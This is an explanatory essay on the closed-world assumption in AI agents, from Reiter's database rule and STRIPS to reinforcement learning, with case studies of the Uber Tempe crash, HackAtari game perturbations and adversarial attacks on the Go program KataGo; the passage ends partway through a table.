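# The closed-world assumption in intelligent agents and Langley's 2020 call for open-world learning

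## What does it mean for an agent to assume a closed world?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it to reach goals. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and game-playing programs are all agents. Most of them act on a model of their surroundings that their designers fixed in advance. These designers make the closed-world assumption, which for agents means assuming that the model is complete and correct and will stay so. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, the computer scientist Pat Langley (2019) asked researchers to build agents that can do without this assumption. The phrase "closed world" is much older than Langley's paper, and logicians and machine-learning researchers use it for narrower ideas.

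### A delivery robot and its model

Suppose a robot carries parcels around one floor of an office building. Its environment model is its representation of which things exist, how they behave and what its own actions do. This robot's model consists of a map and a few operators. The map lists the mail room, a corridor, offices 12 and 14, and the doors between them. Each operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot acts, and its effects, which hold afterwards.

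| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | Robot is next to the door; door is shut | Door is open |
| Move from A to B | Robot is in A; an open door joins A and B | Robot is in B, no longer in A |
| Pick up parcel | Robot and parcel are in the same room; gripper is empty | Gripper holds the parcel |
| Put down parcel | Gripper holds the parcel | Parcel is in the robot's room; gripper is empty |

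A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from the present situation to the goal. For a parcel addressed to office 12, the sequence would be to pick up the parcel, open the mail-room door, move to the corridor, open the office door, move in, and put the parcel down. Research systems use operators of the same form. In *SCOPE* (2026), which concerns planning in open-ended environments, the operator for washing an object requires the agent to be at the object and to hold it, and its effect is that the object is clean. The operators for reading and eating in the same file list no effects, so a planner that relied on them would treat a sandwich as still in hand after the agent had eaten it.

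Other agents have no planner and instead follow a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The policy is often a neural network. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The robot tries actions, a reward signal scores the results (one point per delivered parcel, say), and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step.

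An agent that learns in this way can still assume a closed world. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, point out that traditional Markov decision processes assume a decision maker who knows all the states and actions. They use the learning algorithm RMAX to show how far this assumption can be relaxed. RMAX starts by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, which drives the agent to try it, and then replaces that assumption with the frequencies it observes. It can discover new states along the way, but it needs the list of actions from the start. A delivery robot running RMAX could learn that its wheels slip on the corridor floor, but it could not learn to press a lift button if pressing buttons was not on the list.

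Langley's word for all the knowledge an agent acts on, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it, is "expertise".

### The logician's closed world

The logical sense of the phrase comes from work on databases. An airline's database lists the flights that exist and leaves out the far larger number that do not. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, and concludes that it does not connect them. Reiter turned this habit into a rule that a basic positive fact is assumed false if it cannot be proved from the database. In symbols, if DB ⊬ P(c), then ¬P(c) is added, where P is a predicate and c is one or more names.

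Reiter's small example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the database doesn't state that anyone fails to teach B. To get the expected answer, c and d, someone would have to enter the negative facts by hand, and even this small example has eight of them, compared with four positive ones. The closed-world rule supplies all eight automatically. But Reiter stresses that it requires "no gaps in our knowledge" of the subject. If the person who built the database left out whether a teaches C because they were unsure, the rule would still conclude that a does not.

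The rule can produce a contradiction when a statement leaves open which of two claims is true. Suppose the robot's database contains only the sentence "the parcel is in office 12 or in office 14", or "A or B" for short. Neither A nor B can be proved from this sentence, so the rule adds both "not A" and "not B". The three statements cannot all be true, although the original sentence was sensible. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, where each statement makes at most one positive claim, as in "Every supplier of a part supplies all its subparts". "A or B" makes two positive claims, so a Horn database cannot include it.

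The rule covers less than a robot's designer takes for granted. It settles only statements formed from names and predicates already in the database. It can yield "there is no parcel in office 14", but not "there is no lift" if the database has no word for lifts. In a later abstract, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) lists a separate assumption, domain closure, under which the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Neither assumption concerns the future, so the airline can add a flight tomorrow and apply the same rule to the new list.

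### The classifier's closed world

In machine learning the phrase usually concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, define the assumption this way: any class of object that the system meets in testing or use must have appeared in its training. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) puts it as a condition on sets. If Y_train is the set of classes in the training data and Y_test the set of classes met later, a closed world means

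Y_test ⊆ Y_train,

and an open world means that Y_test contains at least one class that Y_train lacks. Some definitions are stricter: *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) requires the two sets to be equal.

Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. Given a picture of a horse, it divides its probability between "cat" and "dog". It can't be relied on to divide it evenly, which would at least signal that the image was unfamiliar. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on images of handwritten digits and tested it on images of clothing. The network classified some of the clothes as digits with very little uncertainty, while its predictions for some genuine digits were highly uncertain.

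Liu and colleagues illustrate the open-world alternative with a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When a stranger arrives, the robot should recognize that the face is new, ask for a name, take some pictures and learn to recognize the person next time. It has to do more than detect a new class, because the stranger may be a guest, a courier or a dog, and each calls for a different response.

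An agent's closed-world assumption must therefore cover more than classes. Suppose maintenance staff rehang the door of office 12 so that it opens outwards. The robot's camera still sees a door, which is a known class, so Y_test ⊆ Y_train still holds. But the operator "open door" fails because pushing no longer works. Conversely, a new sculpture in the corridor breaks the condition on classes but may not affect any delivery.

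### The agent designer's closed world

In Langley's challenge, the closed-world assumption applies to the whole environment model. The agent assumes that the model's list of objects, properties, actions and effects is complete and correct, and will remain so while the agent operates. The delivery robot's map is incomplete if it lacks one of the building's lifts, and incorrect if it puts office 12 where office 14 is. A map that was right on Monday becomes wrong if builders move a wall on Tuesday.

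Researchers who use the phrase in this wide sense emphasize different parts of it. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, apply it to an environment that the designers assume is "fully understood and unchanging". In their account, an agent in a closed world may still have much to learn, such as how often known things occur, but it never needs a new concept to finish its task. Their example of an agent that does need one is a self-driving car that finds its bridge closed and has to discover that car ferries exist. *NovelGym* (2024) likewise describes closed worlds as those where agents know all task-relevant concepts in advance. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, focus on change over time. They describe a closed world as one where the environment is stationary and the model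 stays fixed after deployment. For planning agents, *RAPid-Learn* (2022) lists what a model can lack: entities, predicates (properties and relations), states and operators.

In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) writes that the usual way of building autonomous agents, by training on very large data sets, depends on two related assumptions: that "the environment will not change in important ways" and that "the agent's expertise will remain accurate and appropriate". Langley's 2020 paper makes the same point without using the phrase "closed world". It says that autonomous systems "share a dependence on accurate models", and that every system in the field will sooner or later meet situations in which its expertise is incomplete or incorrect. The term "closed-world assumption" fits that paper if it refers to this assumption about agents rather than to Reiter's rule.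 A classifier that could label strange objects "unknown" would not have satisfied Langley's call for open-world learning.

### Uncertainty and missing concepts

Modern agents work with probabilities rather than assuming perfect knowledge, but those probabilities cover only the possibilities already in their models.

Suppose the robot does not know whether the corridor door is open or shut, and its model gives a 30% chance that it is shut. This is uncertainty inside the model. The robot has both possibilities, it can look, and Bayes' rule tells it how to revise the figure. Now suppose that builders have replaced the door with a lift, whose steel panels are closed. The robot has no concept of a lift. Its sensor reports "no way through", a report that the model expects 95% of the time from a shut door and 5% of the time from an open one. The probability of "shut" rises to

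(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89.

A second, independent reading of the same kind raises the probability to more than 0.99. The calculation is correct, but it makes the robot increasingly certain about a door that is no longer there, because Bayes' rule can only move probability among the listed states, and the true state is not one of them.

Economists and logicians call this second condition unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. It differs from giving the lift a probability of zero, because an agent that gives an event probability zero has considered the event and gives its opposite probability one. In the models that Schipper surveys, the probability of an event that the agent cannot conceive of is undefined, and so is that of its opposite.

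Schipper's running example shows that such a gap can distort a decision without any error of reasoning. A share in a firm is worth $100, but a lawsuit may lower its value by $20 and an invention may raise it by $20, each with an even chance. The owner, who has never thought of the invention, values the share at $90, while the buyer, who has never thought of the lawsuit, values it at $110. Both have averaged correctly over the possibilities they are aware of, but someone aware of both the lawsuit and the invention would value the share at $100.

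There is also a formal result. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, start from a builder's client who fails to foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the rule, and it would be absurd to say that he knows that he does not know about it. Can the usual models, in which knowledge is a matter of which states an agent can rule out, represent such a person? Let Ω be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred, and U(E) the states in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues ask for the following:

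- An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event, so K(U(E)) is empty.
- An agent unaware of E is also unaware of its own unawareness of E, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Standard models also assume that the agent knows whatever holds in every state (K(Ω) = Ω). Now suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of E. Then it is also unaware of U(E), so it does not know that it does not know U(E). But no agent ever knows U(E), so "the agent does not know U(E)" holds in every state, and the agent must therefore know it. This is a contradiction, so the agent is never unaware of anything. Intuitively, the model gives the agent the full list of states, and unawareness means not having the full list.

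Logicians have since disputed the theorem's scope, arguing that standard models can represent some notions of awareness. Unawareness can still be represented mathematically, and the models in Schipper's survey do this by, for instance, giving agents smaller state spaces than the modeller's. But the theorem does mean that a designer cannot keep the standard model unchanged and treat a missing concept as one more uncertain event.

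A designer can add a catch-all state, "something else". This helps the robot register that its list may be incomplete, which Valdenegro-Toro would class as a known unknown. But the robot still doesn't know what to do in that state, because the state has no operators attached to it. Halpern and colleagues give the decision maker an "explore" action, which may reveal actions it was unaware of. Their agent knows that it may be missing something, though not what, and without that knowledge it would have no reason to explore.

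Systems built for open worlds can still assume that part of their knowledge is complete. The robot planner in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) uses a language model to propose knowledge that its symbolic model lacks, then checks the proposals against what the robot senses. But it assumes that the task instructions already encode any missing object concepts and predicates. The delivery robot could therefore work out how to use the lift, provided that its instructions mentioned one.

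## Why do designers build agents on a fixed model?

Designers know that buildings, roads and customers change, but they still fix the model for two reasons. A planner must predict the effects of its actions with little computation, and the standard guarantees for learning algorithms hold only while the environment's rules stay the same.

### What an action leaves unchanged

When the delivery robot opens the door of office 12, the parcel stays in its gripper and office 14 stays where it was. A program that reasons strictly by logic can't assume this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Frame Problem*, someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Suppose the program's only rules are that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving an object gives it the new position. The program can prove that the object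 is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The designer has to add rules that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

Researchers call these additions frame axioms. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them. A warehouse robot with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000 statements, each saying that a particular action does not change a particular property. The frame problem is how to describe actions without writing all of these statements down.

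Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, proposed a convention that many later planners kept. STRIPS was a program for planning a robot's movements. An earlier program, by Green, had treated the whole of planning as a logical proof, and so it needed an axiom stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. After every move in its search, it might have to prove again that a given box was still in place. Nilsson and Fikes let each operator name only the relations it affects, and their program assumes that all the others remain valid. Besides its preconditions, an operator has a delete list of facts that stop being true and an add list of facts that become true:

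**push(u, x, y)**: the robot pushes object u from place x to place y
- Preconditions: u is at x; the robot is at x
- Delete list: u is at x; the robot is at x
- Add list: u is at y; the robot is at y

A second operator, goto(x, y), moves the robot alone. In one of their examples the robot starts at place a, with object B at b and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS finds a plan of three steps:

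| Step | Deleted | Added | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(a, c) | Robot at a | Robot at c | B at b; C at c |
| push(C, c, b) | Robot at c; C at c | Robot at b; C at b | B at b |
| push(B, b, k) | Robot at b; B at b | Robot at k; B at k | C at b |

The last step requires B to be at b. Neither earlier step mentions B, so the program keeps this fact without extra computation, whereas a program with frame axioms would have to prove it once for each earlier action. The convention also saves memory. Nilsson and Fikes expected a robot's starting model to contain hundreds of facts, most of them about rooms, walls and doors that no operator changes. STRIPS stores these facts once and records each later situation as two short lists of differences.

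Reiter's database rule treats a missing fact as false, and the STRIPS convention similarly assumes that an action changes only what its operator lists. This goes wrong if the lists are incomplete. The Encyclopedia article describes a robot that takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the operator mentions only the cup, the database still has the spoon in the cupboard. The convention also goes wrong when something other than the robot changes the world. If builders remove a wall overnight, it stays on the robot's map because no operator has deleted it. In lecture slides on the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list among its limitations that it includes only known actions, with no hidden outside actions or unnamed events.

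The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more basic objection. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. Nobody would give a robot this concept, but it shows that assuming persistence by default is sensible only after someone has picked objects and properties that mostly persist, and the designer picks them before the robot starts work. Logicians have since found several ways to state the default formally so that new information can override it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

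### What an action requires

Another difficulty is that however many preconditions a designer lists for an action, someone can think of one more. The delivery robot's operator "open door" requires the robot to be next to a shut door. In a real building, the door must also be unlocked, with no boxes behind it and hinges that haven't seized. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other.

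McCarthy imagines giving an old puzzle to a difficult listener. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The listener suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't exclude one either. He then proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

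McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The designer states that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The rule adds the assumption that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If someone later reports a leak, the conclusion that the boat can cross no longer follows. McCarthy treats this step as a rule of inference in a puzzle, which by convention mentions everything relevant, but as a conjecture on a real river bank. A designer who fixes an agent's model assumes that the model, like a puzzle, leaves out nothing relevant.

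Another of McCarthy's examples is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, use it to distinguish three obstacles. The agent's language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and there may be too many to check before every action.

Default rules like McCarthy's spare the agent from checking every condition, but Ginsberg and Smith found them computationally demanding too. In a room with n blocks, each block has n − 1 places it cannot go because another block is there, so a program that records every obstruction in advance stores n(n − 1) of them, or 9,900 for 100 blocks. The rules also get more complicated if rods join some of the blocks, because pushing one block may move another out of its way. Ginsberg and Smith prefer a few general constraints, such as "no two blocks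 are in the same place". Their program works out the result of an action and rejects the action if the result breaks a constraint. This takes hardly any longer than working out the result alone.

The designer must still specify which constraints can block which actions. A potato in the exhaust may stop a car, but Ginsberg and Smith doubt that one in a space shuttle nozzle would prevent take-off. They also set aside conditions that the agent's language cannot express. The lift that replaced the robot's corridor door is one such condition. A longer list of preconditions would not have helped, because the robot had no concept of a lift.

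### Knowing that one folder is complete

Some planners give up part of the closed-world assumption. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner for a "softbot", a software agent that issues UNIX commands. The softbot cannot know every file on a computer, so it shouldn't assume a file doesn't exist just because the database lacks it. But an agent that never assumes its information is complete has trouble with a request such as "write-protect every file in the folder /tex", because it can't tell when it has finished.

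XII handles this with local closed-world statements. The command "ls -a" lists all the files in a folder. After running it on /tex, the softbot records the files it found and also a statement, LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), which means that the database now contains every file f in that folder. To find out later whether some file is in /tex, the softbot proceeds as follows:

1. If the database has an entry for the fact, the softbot uses the recorded value, true or false.
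2. If there is no entry but a local closed-world statement covers the fact, the fact is false.
3. If no such statement covers it, the fact is unknown and the softbot has to look.

The softbot can lose these statements. Compressing a file makes its length unknown, so the softbot no longer knows the lengths of all the files in that folder. Moving a file out of the folder keeps the statement true, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

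Golden and colleagues tested the method on 22 file searches and relocations, 13 of which had a solution. Local closed-world statements reduced the number of plans the softbot examined from 3,707 to 420, the steps it executed from 724 to 55, and its computing time from 966 seconds to 109. These figures understate the difference, because without the statements the softbot hit a 100-second limit on eight of the problems. Much of the benefit came from impossible goals, because the statements let the softbot stop once it had looked everywhere instead of continuing to search.

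De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, reach a similar compromise using logic. They start from a fast question-answering procedure that is correct only if the knowledge base is complete. An agent can still use it in an open world if its sensors supply every relevant missing fact before the procedure runs.

XII keeps much of the wider assumption. Its designers must specify all the effects of every operator, although an effect may be that some value becomes unknown. They also assume that the agent's beliefs are correct and that no hidden outside event makes them false, which amounts to assuming that the world changes more slowly than the agent plans and acts. The softbot relaxes this a little by giving its beliefs expiry times and recovering from some errors.

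*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* drops the list of objects instead. It presents PSIPLAN, a way of representing knowledge for domains where the set of all objects is unknown or infinite. A delivery robot using PSIPLAN could plan without a list of every parcel in the building. PSIPLAN assumes that actions are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Both planners allow for unknown facts but rely on the designer's account of what actions do. Neither was built for a case like the rehung door of office 12, where the operator is wrong.

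### Learning by trial and error

The standard theory of reinforcement learning also assumes a fixed environment, even though the agent learns from results and does not need operators. In a Markov decision process, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the average reward for taking that action there. Neither changes over time, and nor do the sets of states and actions. If pushing the door of office 12 opens it with probability 0.98 on Monday, the probability is still 0.98 on Friday. Researchers call such a process stationary. The agent need not know P and R in advance, but they must be fixed quantities that it can learn about from experience.

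The proof for Q-learning, a classic algorithm, shows where this matters. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose it takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then mixes its old estimate with the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

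where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the weight of the new evidence. The correct values, Q*, satisfy

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum is over all states s′. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the learning rates for every state and action satisfy

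Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞,

where i counts the times the agent has tried that action in that state. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* spell out that the agent must visit every pair of state and action infinitely often, and that the theorem tacitly assumes finite sets of states and actions.

P and R define the target Q*. If staff rehang the door, P changes and Q* changes with it, so the values learned from earlier experience are wrong. The conditions on the learning rates then slow the correction. The first sum ensures that the agent can correct a starting estimate however wrong it is. The second makes random noise die out and forces the rates to shrink towards zero. Setting αᵢ = 1/i satisfies both. If the reward comes at once and the attempt then ends, this makes the estimate the average of all past rewards. If pushing the door earned one point on each of the first 1,000 attempts and nothing afterwards,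 the average would still be half a point after another 1,000 failures. A constant learning rate would follow the change faster, but its squares add up to infinity, so the theorem does not cover it.

The requirement of infinitely many visits applies only to a fixed list of states and actions, so Q-learning, like RMAX, cannot learn an action that its designer left out. Watkins and Dayan concede that their condition on how the agent samples states and actions may seem strong, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

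### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a program trains on examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs of doors marked "open" or "shut". The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, which means that no example influences another and that one fixed probability distribution generates both the examples and the cases the program meets in use. This assumption is stricter than the classifier's closed world, which requires only that no new classes appear, because the mix of cases must also stay the same.

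The assumption allows a designer to predict performance from a test. Suppose a trained classifier gets 4% of n fresh test photographs wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that this figure is misleading:

P(|test error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 photographs and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.013, so the designer can be almost 99% confident that the true error rate is at most 9%.

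But "true error" means the error rate on the distribution that supplied the test photographs. Suppose 90% of those photographs show doors by day, where the classifier errs 2% of the time, and 10% show doors at night, where it errs 22% of the time, for an average of 4%. If the office moves its deliveries to the night, the robot will misjudge 22% of doors, even though the classifier is the same and every door is still either open or shut. A larger test would not have revealed this problem, because it would only have measured the 4% more precisely.

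### Search, testing and everyday use

A fixed model also makes an agent easier to check. Suppose the delivery robot works in a corridor and three rooms, each with one door to the corridor. The robot can be in any of these four places, the parcel can be in any of the four or in the gripper, and each door is open or shut, which gives 4 × 5 × 2³ = 160 situations. A computer can run the planner from all 160 and confirm that every plan ends in a delivery. Each added yes-or-no property doubles that number, so designers have a reason to leave out properties that rarely matter.

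Designers cannot make such a list of changes they have not thought of. Testers can invent some, but designers who learn what these are can prepare the agent for exactly those. In DARPA's research programme on open-world novelty, the evaluators therefore hid the changes from the agents' designers. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) consider this secrecy essential but acknowledge that it makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify.

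In many jobs the closed-world assumption is close enough to the truth. Holder and colleagues want agents that can do without it, but they also list successes that depend on stable conditions. Routing software saves the delivery company UPS $300 million to $400 million a year in fuel, wages and vehicle costs. Millions of people rely on tax software every year, and NASA runs missions with planning and scheduling programs. Specialists understand these domains well, and the underlying assumptions change little. Tax rules do change, but governments usually announce the changes early enough for the publisher to revise the software before the next returns are due. Reinforcement learning has had some of its best results in games, where the rules are the same in every match.

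Developers can also revise the model themselves. Makers of self-driving cars collect data from many vehicles, retrain the software and issue a new version, which stays fixed while the car drives. Holder and colleagues do not count this as open-world AI, because an open-world agent has to recognize the change and adapt to it by itself, in real time.

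## What goes wrong when the world differs from the model?

When an agent cannot adapt on its own, the way it fails depends on how the world differs from its model. The agent may encounter something its model has no category for. It may have learned to rely on a pattern that held in training only by chance. An opponent may play in a way that no training partner did, or an event the designers foresaw may happen on a scale they didn't expect.

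### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

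The car's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The class "other" had no goal, so the software treated objects in it as standing still. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

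| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
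| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors gave the car more than five seconds' warning that something was there. But each time the software changed its label for the woman, it erased the record of her movement across the road, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB traced this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The world was still closed by the classifier's definition, because "pedestrian" was one of the known classes, but the environment model did not include a pedestrian who crosses in the middle of a block. Like the catch-all state in the delivery robot's model, the label "other" did not help, because it gave the car no useful action to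 take.

The model in Uber's software left out jaywalkers, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², at which a car needs at least

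v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away and could have stopped within its limits. In the last 1.2 seconds the design made matters worse. To avoid braking hard at false alarms, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard. It was also not designed to brake hard just to soften a crash that it could no longer prevent. The car hit her at 39 mph.

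The missing category explains why the software failed, but the death had other causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the victim's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

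Uber's engineers changed the software so that it treated a pedestrian anywhere on the road as possibly about to cross, and kept an object's history when the object's class changed. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the repair worked for jaywalkers, but the simulation didn't test how the car would treat anything else its designers had left out.

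### An opponent that stands still

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The paddle's height is therefore a good clue to the ball's height, and earlier research had found that agents trained on Pong learn to use it. But maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent's choices highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so an observer would think the agent was following the ball.

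Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on old Atari games altered with their software, HackAtari, which overwrites cells in the game's memory. In one variation of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, so the agent can no longer use the opponent's movement as a clue. The task is no harder, since the agent still has to meet the ball with its paddle. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, typically won the ordinary game by 18 points and lost the altered one by 15.

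HackAtari offers more than 200 variations, and the main experiment used 32 across 17 games. Most of the 32 were meant to make the game easier or change only its appearance. Six kinds of agent played from the screen image: PPO, IMPALA, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and three algorithms derived from DQN. Others received information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions. All the agents had trained only on the original games, and none could learn during the test.

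For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The table gives typical scores for five of the games, before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Casual human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
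| Freeway (cross a busy road): traffic stops | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo (rescue a joey): no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The human players improved on 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA's score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15, and the other agents that played from the screen did even worse. In Kangaroo, the agents had favoured fighting enemies over reaching the joey, and they scored nothing once there were no enemies.

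However, IMPALA's average score on the altered games in the main experiment stayed above that of professional human testers. SCoBots, agents that use decision trees to choose actions from a description of the objects on the screen, lost the least, about 20% overall. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, but most changes to gameplay still did. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more for this kind of adaptation than its learning algorithm.

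Does the title's claim about human intelligence follow? A footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task, which is much narrower than most readers would assume. The way the study measures adaptation also matters. It compares scores relative to those of an agent that acts at random:

change = [(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|,

where S and S′ are the scores on the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the random agent's scores. In both versions of Pong, the random agent loses by about 20.6 points. PPO's change is therefore about −85%, IMPALA's is −10% and that of the human players is +55%. But the people gained only three points and still lost by 12, whereas IMPALA lost three points and still won by 6. On this game the people adapted better and played much worse.

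The human comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well, so the results don't show how agents and people compare on a typical change. Everyone played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning while playing it. Some people may also have known about the change in advance, since a sample instruction page in the paper's appendix includes the information that all the cars have stopped.

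None of this affects the main finding, which is that a high score on the original game did not show that an agent had learned the skill the game was supposed to require. The study gives much weaker support to a general ranking of machine and human intelligence.

### A ring of stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

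The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this and trained the adversary again. This time it found what they call the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then lets it surround and capture.

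The cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The board and the rules had not changed, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But in a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, and KataGo had trained against copies of itself, which do not play like the adversary.

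Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from positions containing such rings. In another, the researchers alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in the type KataGo uses. The table shows how often the attacks won, with the number of positions searched per move where it matters.

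| Defence | Existing attacks | Attacks trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096 positions) | – |
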